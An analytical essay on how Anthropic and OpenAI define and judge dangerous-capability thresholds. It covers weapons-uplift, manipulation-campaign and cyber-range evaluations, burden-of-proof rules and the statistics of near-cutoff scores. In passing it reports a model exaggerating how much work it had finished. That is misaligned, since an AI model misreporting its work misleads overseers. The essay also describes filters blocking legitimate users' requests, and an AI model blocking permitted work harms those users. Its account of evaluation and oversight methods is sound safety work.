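| 3.0 (February) | Significantly helps attackers cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April) | No change | Clarifies that AI capabilities as a whole must advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
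| 3.3 (May) | Substitutes for scarce experts in developing weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more | No change |
| 3.4 (July) | No change | Clarifies that overall progress must speed up, however much AI contributes to it |

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a lower threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the company released version 3.0, which has no entry-level threshold. In the new text, Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but version 3.4 still has none for AI research.

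The July change specifies that progress is compared with its earlier pace, rather than with the pace it would have without AI. In the example above, suppose that computing power becomes scarce and progress without AI help would slow from ninefold a year to threefold, but AI systems doing research bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with a world without it, since two years of threefold progress also give a ninefold gain. Under version 3.4 this doubling does not count, because progress is no faster than before.

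Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This describes the danger fairly, but it delays the warning. If computing power stopped being scarce, the acceleration that the shortage had hidden would appear all at once. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

Wording a threshold better also doesn't improve the evidence about whether a model has reached it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument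 left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

The change to the novel weapons threshold has drawn more criticism. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the old wording covered models that "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers only those that "functionally substitute" for experts. The August report accepts that Anthropic's models may give significant help without meeting the new threshold.

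The revision also made the threshold easier to cross in one respect. The old version applied to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and the new one includes weapons that could do about as much. A model that can replace an expert on a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would therefore cross only the new threshold, while a model that greatly helps a team but cannot replace an expert could have crossed only the old one. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about.

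The timing makes that explanation hard to assess. Version 3.3 took effect on May 26, two weeks before the June 9 date on the first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders can't tell from the dates whether the company rewrote the threshold to correct a badly written rule or to accommodate a new model. thezvi argues that companies should need much stronger reasons than they do now to change a rule when a model is about to be tested against it, and should sometimes honour a threshold even when they think the crossing "should not count".

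The same critic no longer takes the thresholds literally "in either direction". He expects a company to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, and to add safeguards for a plainly risky model that has technically stayed below one. Anthropic, for example, decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but still restricted access to its abilities in dual-use biology, meaning research that can serve both medicine and weapons.

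### The missing cyber threshold

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed cyber operations among the abilities to be investigated, but did not yet set a level that would require stronger safeguards. The 2026 versions omit them from the table of thresholds.

OpenAI has both a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to release, had reached the Critical level. The same hacking skills would not put an Anthropic model over any of Anthropic's thresholds.

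The argument for leaving cyber out is that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. thezvi understands this argument but finds the omission odd, and he thinks that in practice a company has to deal with the risk. Anthropic's August report partly supports his view. The company raised its rating for the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

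## How results near the line become an official judgement

After testing a model, its developer makes a *determination*, an official judgement on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Staff weigh test scores, expert opinions and their own experience of using the model without a formula, and this evidence can support different conclusions.

When a result is near the threshold, the judgement depends on where the burden of proof lies. Companies have used two opposite rules. Under one, the developer must add safeguards unless it can reach a *rule-out*, a finding that the model is clearly below the threshold. Under the other, the model counts as below the threshold until somebody shows that it is above.

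### Claude Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons

Anthropic published its determinations for Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, is the same model with more filters. Three automated tests were relevant to CB-1, the level at which a model significantly helps people with basic training make known weapons.

| Test | Result | Cutoff for a notable result |
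|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a dangerous virus, task 1 | 0.81 | Above 0.80 |
| Planning how to acquire a dangerous virus, task 2 | 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the average of expert virologists |
| Designing viral DNA that gets past safety screening | 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens |

In the DNA test, the model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into a virus without alerting the companies that make DNA to order. It has to meet five criteria for all ten pathogens, using at least one method, before Anthropic registers even "low concern". An attacker needs only one pathogen, yet under this rule a model that succeeded with nine would cause no more concern than a model that failed with all ten. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory, not because of the cutoff.

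Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 "may" have crossed the CB-1 threshold. It said full confidence was difficult, and treated the model as if it had. This took little extra work, because the filters, access controls and other protections already existed for earlier models.

For CB-2, the level at which a model can stand in for a scarce specialist in novel weapons, the company asked for much more evidence of danger. Several results suggested that Mythos 5.1 had crossed this threshold. In the RNA design test, Anthropic gave the model eight attempts and compared its average with human participants' results. The model passed the first benchmark, the 75th percentile of the human scores, on both parts of the test. One attempt at predicting how sequences behave beat the best human, but the second benchmark requires the model's average to do that. The model also passed the benchmark for predicting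 whether altered virus shells will package their contents, by outscoring a specialised protein model.

The crop disease exercise had perhaps the most worrying result. Teams with plant disease specialists scored only slightly higher than teams of general microbiologists, and the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the organisers, Frontier Design Group, agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although the specialists still spotted technical problems that the model missed.

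Anthropic weighed these results against the opinions of experts who had worked through attack scenarios with the model. The biologists' median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the rating for help at the level of a world-leading specialist. Testers also found that the model rarely had new ideas, built on weak questions instead of challenging them, sometimes misdescribed published findings and presented guesses as firm estimates. Anthropic called these weaknesses disqualifying and determined, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2.

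That reading of the threshold is reasonable, because the automated tests cover short, well-defined tasks, while a weapons programme would need good judgement over months. Anthropic describes the RNA and virus shell tests as "necessary but insufficient" signs of danger, so a model that fails them is presumably below CB-2, but one that passes may be too. No score on these two tests alone could have put Mythos 5.1 over the threshold. The decision depended on the expert opinions, and Anthropic has not said how many new ideas or how few mistakes would have changed it.

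The evidence of the model's weaknesses is imperfect because most of the experts used an earlier version that Anthropic had made willing to answer harmful requests. The company suspects that the faults were somewhat worse in that version, but says that the final model has similar faults and that the difference only modestly lowers its confidence. Better prompts and tools also fixed some of the problems, though not the shortage of ideas.

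Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. In the new exercises, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Unless Anthropic names a cutoff for such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 or a saving of 30 days would cross the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this small improvement probably didn't take the model over it, but he isn't convinced that the method will catch a sudden jump in advance.

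### A manipulation score in the danger range

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation or cyberattacks. The company covers both in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements such as California's and the EU's. A model reaches Tier 2 for manipulation if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

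Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training on simulated social media. Over several simulated weeks, the model created accounts, posted messages and tracked the response, while the simulation banned some accounts and limited how often others could post. In one campaign, the model tried to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other, it tried to inflame divisions within a country. The table gives the median score over eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

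| Model | Discouraging voters (out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The scores for Mythos 5.1 fell within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classified the result as "inconclusive" and gave two reasons. The first was that the scores were so close to the maximum that the test no longer separated models near the threshold (*saturation*). The second was that Claude had played the targets of the campaign, and success against simulated people may not carry over to real ones.

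The objection about simulated people is sound, because part of the Tier 2 definition is about real trust and lasting changes of belief. But Anthropic could have raised it before running the test. If success against simulated targets can never establish Tier 2, a score in the "Tier 2 range" is only a reason for the company to look further.

Saturation is a weaker reason for doubt. When a model gets a near-perfect score, the test can't show how far above a level the model is, but the score gives little reason to think the model is below it. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test. The versions with full safety training refused to take part in either campaign.

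### Judging AI research without usable tests

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher, which would have put it over the AI research threshold the company then used. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model. In one that involved making a piece of code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up, according to the AI education company SmarterX. The cutoff was 300, which represented 40 hours of human work.

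Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that this answer covers every probability from 0% to 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

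Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. Following up on only the higher answers also corrects mistakes in only one direction, because anyone who wrongly chose the lowest answer keeps it.

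One of the five participants never directly answered the original question, but Anthropic still reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that this counted a missing response as a negative one, and expected the company to correct it. METR also criticised the survey's wording. Employees were told that their answers would help rule the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

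Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its reasons came largely from outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Its review was published in May, so it could draw on evidence from public use that Anthropic couldn't have had when it released the model in February.

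In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz similarly thought that Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing safeguards, but that "the system for that has broken down".

By the time Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it had stopped running the old automated tests of AI research, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It now relied mainly on the experience of its own staff, who had used the model extensively and did not think it was close to replacing them, especially the more senior researchers. They saw it state guesses as facts, exaggerate how much work it had finished and repeat actions that weren't working. Mythos 5.1 also scored below 85% on CoBench, the test built from problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved.

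METR's own tests of Mythos 5.1 supported this. The model was particularly impressive at training a small language model quickly, a task with a clear measure of success, but it fell short of experts in open-ended research and in judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said it had not set out to check whether the model met any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

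### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI added safeguards to its Astra model before determining whether the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal testing, the company announced that it could not rule this out. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

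OpenAI moved testing of Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning for signs of risky actions. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

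Twenty-five days later, OpenAI determined that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

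The first route to the Critical level requires attacks on "many" systems, and OpenAI described expert assessments of one browser and one operating system. OpenAI did not argue that this fell short of "many", although a company that wanted to stay below the line could have done so. It also responded to a perfect score by building a harder test before making its determination, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with its manipulation result unresolved.

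OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the determination. Fortune (2026) reports that it was the first model at this level that the company had planned to release. Under its framework, OpenAI can release a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, so the release depended on another judgement, about the safeguards. In tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also uses filters, monitoring and restricted access to deal with requests that the model does not refuse. OpenAI did not say in its announcement what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

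### Ruling out danger or proving it

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. Under a rule that treats a model as dangerous unless the developer is 95% sure it is below the threshold, this model is judged dangerous, because the developer is only 70% sure. Under a rule that treats a model as safe unless the developer is 95% sure it is above the threshold, the same model is judged safe. The two rules give opposite verdicts for any estimate between 5% and 95%.

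OpenAI required a rule-out for Astra in August. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. It had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. It still applies that rule to CB-1. With Opus 4.6, by contrast, Anthropic could no longer use its usual rule-out tests for AI research, and it decided based on the survey that the model had not crossed the threshold. For manipulation, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not "conclusively" reached Tier 2, a standard that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to show danger.

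The formula for the least harmful cutoff helps to choose between the rules. Acting on a 5% chance of a crossing makes sense if missing a real one is 19 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, while waiting for 95% makes sense only if the reverse is true. Waiting for 95% is hard to defend when the safeguards are filters that inconvenience some biologists and the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Halting all development would do far more harm than adding a filter, so a developer could reasonably demand stronger evidence first.

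Requiring a rule-out also has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. As models get near-perfect scores on more tests, developers will also find it harder to rule anything out. If every doubtful case counts as a crossing, nearly every strong model will be judged over the line, and outsiders will learn little from the verdict about which ones are most dangerous. Intermediate warning levels could reduce this problem.

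The two rules also give developers different incentives to improve their tests. A developer that must rule out danger has reason to improve poor tests, because it has to add safeguards whenever the results are unclear. If someone must prove danger instead, poor tests can work in the developer's favour. It can call the results inconclusive and carry on, while a better test might only show that the system is dangerous. This is a strong argument for requiring a rule-out when the developer both runs the tests and makes the determination, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

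### The disputed doubling

The rules now matter most for Anthropic's AI research threshold, especially the part about doubling the pace of AI progress. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Describing that as "less than 2" is correct but doesn't show readers how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

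METR staff then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's progress from the inside. Their main measurement used the company's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

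These figures neither rule out a doubling nor prove one. If the uncertainty in the main estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true factor has roughly a 40% chance of being above 2. By the cost formula, Anthropic should then treat the threshold as crossed unless a needless response would be at least two-thirds (0.4 / 0.6) as bad as a missed crossing.

The verdict also depends on how much of the acceleration has to come from AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. For AI alone to double the pace, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast, because 80% of the extra 1.25 is 1.

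In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had not observed a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which could mean that AI alone must double the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the policy as requiring only that overall progress double and that AI could plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

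METR was more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic designed the threshold to give warning while the risk is still low.

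Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz disputes this, citing METR's estimate of the acceleration. METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was not certain. That supports Anthropic's view that the model cannot replace its staff, but it does not settle whether progress has doubled.

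### Whether companies fit their thresholds to their models

These cases give some support to Mowshowitz's charge that companies change a threshold once a seemingly harmless model has crossed it. Anthropic dropped its entry-level research threshold two weeks after admitting that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out. It also stopped using its automated research tests after models had passed them. Both decisions have innocent explanations, since a test that models already pass is little help in assessing the next one, and a threshold can turn out to be badly designed. But each change also made an official crossing less likely.

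The same companies have repeatedly added safeguards that their own verdicts did not require. Anthropic did so for Opus 4 in 2025 and for Mythos 5.1 in dual-use biology. On September 22, 2026, it announced the same expanded biological safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5. It also blocked potentially harmful hacking with Fable 5.1, although it put the model in the lower of its two cyber tiers. These measures turn away legitimate users, so a company that cared only about avoiding burdens would have had little reason to take them.

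Voluntary safeguards don't fully address the charge, because a company can withdraw them without breaking its policy. This matters less for biology, where crossing CB-2 would mainly require protections over a wider range of uses, and Anthropic has already expanded those protections. It matters more for AI research, where officially crossing the threshold could lead to compulsory outside review and, in some circumstances, a delay to development.

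Anthropic has allowed some outside review without declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. METR's staff had extensive access, and METR says it received no payment. But Anthropic controlled which evidence METR could publish. For the earlier review of the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether but did not. The charge is therefore more convincing for AI research than for biology.

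Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic declares that it has crossed the threshold and accepts the duties that follow, that would be good evidence against Mowshowitz's charge. Changing the definition again would strengthen the charge.

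## How chance and test conditions move a model across the line

A model can cross a cutoff even when neither the model nor the cutoff changes. Models often respond differently to the same task, so their scores vary between runs. Scores also depend on how much computation the testers allow, how many attempts they count and how they treat refusals. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on a virus-acquisition task with a cutoff of 0.80, and any of these choices can move a score by much more than 0.01.

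### Sampling error near a cutoff

Suppose a model would succeed in 78% of attempts in the long run, and its developer treats it as dangerous if it scores above 0.80. The correct verdict is that it is below the line. If the trials are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n trials is:

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × 0.78^k × 0.22^(n − k)

To score above 0.80 in 10 trials, the model needs 9 or 10 successes. The chance of 9 is 10 × 0.78^9 × 0.22, or 0.235, and the chance of 10 is 0.78^10, or 0.083. The model therefore has about a 32% chance of scoring above 0.80. The last column of the table shows how often two teams would reach opposite verdicts if each ran the same test on the same model.

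| Trials | Successes needed | Chance of a wrong verdict | Chance that two teams disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 32% | 43% |
| 100 | 81 | 28% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 801 | 6% | 11% |

Going from 10 trials to 100 barely helps, because the typical random error is still about 4 percentage points and the model is only 2 points below the line. Reducing the chance of a wrong verdict to 5% takes about 1,200 trials, or about 4,500 for a model with a true rate of 79%.

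With few trials, even the wording of the rule matters. If the cutoff is "at least 0.80" instead of "above 0.80", 8 successes in 10 are enough, and the chance that this model crosses it rises from 32% to 62%.

### What two successes in ten can show

An exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 2 successes in 10, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 3%, the rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of doing this well or better. The upper end is about 56%, the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of doing this badly or worse. Any cutoff between those two rates falls inside the interval.

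Larger samples give narrower intervals, but these are still wide compared with the margins in some safety decisions. If a score of 0.81 came from 100 right-or-wrong answers, the interval would run from 0.72 to 0.88.

### The 32-step network attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

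| Model | Runs with up to 100 million tokens | Full completions | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0% to 52% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 | 0 | 0% to 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 2 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |

Zero successes in 10 or 15 runs is weaker evidence of a low success rate than it looks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists Opus 4.5 at 0 of 15, GPT-5.3 Codex at 0 of 10 and Opus 4.6 at 0 of 10, and puts all three models' success rates below 5%. But AISI continued only five runs each of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex beyond 10 million tokens. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. AISI would need 72 runs with no completions to bring the upper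 end of the confidence interval below 5%.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the 6 of 10 came from a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one that had scored 3 of 10. On this range alone, the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine completions between them in 20 runs, their scores would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because the April version had never finished it. The May report also gives GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10 instead of 2, without explaining the difference.

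The average number of steps completed shows differences between models that never finished. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the April version of Mythos Preview. A cutoff based on full completions would treat Opus 4.6 the same as GPT-4o, which averaged fewer than two steps, though it had a budget of only 10 million tokens.

### Why a cutoff needs a budget

Testers limit the number of tokens a model can process in each attempt, and a higher limit gives it more time to explore the network and recover from mistakes. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% on The Last Ones when AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million. They call this a gain in completion rate, but every model in their table from before April 2026 has a completion rate of zero, so the figure probably refers to the number of steps completed. A 59% gain would, for example, take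 a model from 10 steps to about 16. AISI found no sign that the gains were leveling off at 100 million tokens.

A cutoff is undefined unless it names a token budget, because the same model can fall on either side of it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which is about 5.4 points in this illustration. At that rate, the model would score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens and 23% with 20 million, so the testers' choice of budget would determine whether it crossed a 20% cutoff.

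AISI ran that study with the security company Irregular, using models released up to November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10 and the most expensive run cost less than $60, which would not deter many attackers. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per successful attack. A tester could set the budget according to what a plausible attacker would spend, instead of choosing a round number of tokens.

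AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time, so that it can compare old and new models under the same conditions. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the difficulty at which they start to fail. But a budget chosen to keep progress measurable will understate what the newest models can do, so a developer shouldn't use the results to argue that a model is below a danger threshold.

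Some tests limit steps and time rather than tokens. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives models 150 steps to break into a website and 500 to attack the network behind it, with two hours for each task. A cutoff stated in tokens can't be applied to these results without more information.

The budget is one part of *elicitation*, the effort testers put into prompts, tools, attempts and computing to bring out what a model can do. Another part is the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example from 2024 in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in its first evaluation. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's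 abilities but never an upper bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model.

That conclusion is right in principle, but some failures are more informative than others. A model is less likely to have a hidden ability if it still fails after testers have tried several scaffolds and budgets, and its score has stopped rising, than if it failed a single low-budget test. Developers can show that the score has stopped rising by plotting it against the budget.

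### Unequal budgets in the RNA test

Elicitation also matters when the cutoff is a human score. In the RNA design test Anthropic used for its novel weapons threshold, human participants were told to take no more than two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens.

The model and the human specialists had similar amounts of time but very different budgets. A million tokens cost at most about $50 at the list price of Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. If a specialist's time is worth $200 an hour, each human attempt cost $400 to $600. The model's token allowance was also a hundredth of what AISI gives models on its network range.

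Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a larger token budget would have changed the result. AISI's findings come from hacking tasks, and it notes that METR has found signs that extra tokens may help less with some software tasks. But Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold, and the model's average had not passed the best human score, the harder of the test's two benchmarks. Repeating the test with ten million tokens would be cheap and would show whether the average rises.

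### A rule that one success always triggers

Anterola and colleagues propose a cutoff for cyberattack capability that would apply to every company. A developer would have to add safeguards when a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is "distinguishable from zero" with a budget of 100 million tokens, a fixed scaffold and a number of trials chosen in advance. To keep a single lucky run from triggering the requirement, they count the rate as distinguishable only if the lower end of its exact confidence interval is above zero.

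This safeguard has no effect because the rule is the same as "at least one success". A model with a true success rate of zero can never succeed, so a single success rules out zero and always puts the lower end of the interval above it. The lower end is 0.25% for 1 success in 10 and 0.0025% for 1 in 1,000.

The chance that it fires is 1 − (1 − p)^n for a model with a true success rate of p in n trials, and this rises with every trial added:

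| True success rate | 10 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

One real success proves that a model can complete the attack, which is a sensible reason to act. But the proposal leaves the number of trials open. Choosing the number in advance prevents a company from stopping at a convenient moment, but the company can still choose five. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would then have a 33% chance of failing every trial, compared with 11% if the company ran ten. A company that tested more thoroughly would therefore be more likely to trigger its own safeguards.

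Anterola and colleagues considered a positive cutoff such as 5%, but preferred zero because any other number would need to be justified. They point out that no model from before 2026 had finished the range. But a cutoff of zero still involves an implicit choice about the number of trials, which determines how small a success rate the rule will detect.

Suppose instead that the rule required the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%. A model would then need 3 successes in 10 trials, or 11 in 100, to trigger it. A model with a true rate of 20% would trigger the rule only 32% of the time in 10 trials but 99% of the time in 100, while a model with a true rate of 1% would almost never trigger it. Extra trials would make the verdict more accurate, though ten would be far too few. If the developer had to rule out danger, it would look at the upper end of the interval, and a small sample would count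 against the model.

### Success once, on average or every time

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs a model to succeed only once, while a company that wants to replace an employee needs it to succeed nearly every time. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.8^3) and a less than 1% chance of succeeding all three times. *AgentCyberRange* reports results as "Pass@3", which usually means that a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so its results can't be compared directly with a success rate per attempt.

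The formula for repeated attempts can exaggerate how much they help, because it assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks are coin flips, the average success rate is 50%. With three attempts at each task, the model would solve 62.5% of them, because retrying helps only on the mixed tasks. If every task were a coin flip, it would solve 87.5%.

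Requiring a model to answer consistently can lower even a very high score. Suppose a model always gets 80 of a test's 100 questions right and has a 75% chance of getting each of the other 20 right on any try. It would average 95% on a single try, but only about 88% if the testers gave credit only for questions it got right three times in a row. The model would therefore typically reach a 90% cutoff on a single try but miss it under the stricter rule.

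These choices matter little when a model almost always succeeds or fails. Zero Energy, a newer AISI range, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs with the model's safeguards off. The exact confidence interval for its success rate starts at 74%, so the model is clearly above any cutoff lower than that. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

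GPT-6 Astra finished 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its success rate is 100% if the broken run is left out and 92% if it counts as a failure. Under a rule that required success in every run, the verdict would depend on how evaluators counted a fault unrelated to the model.

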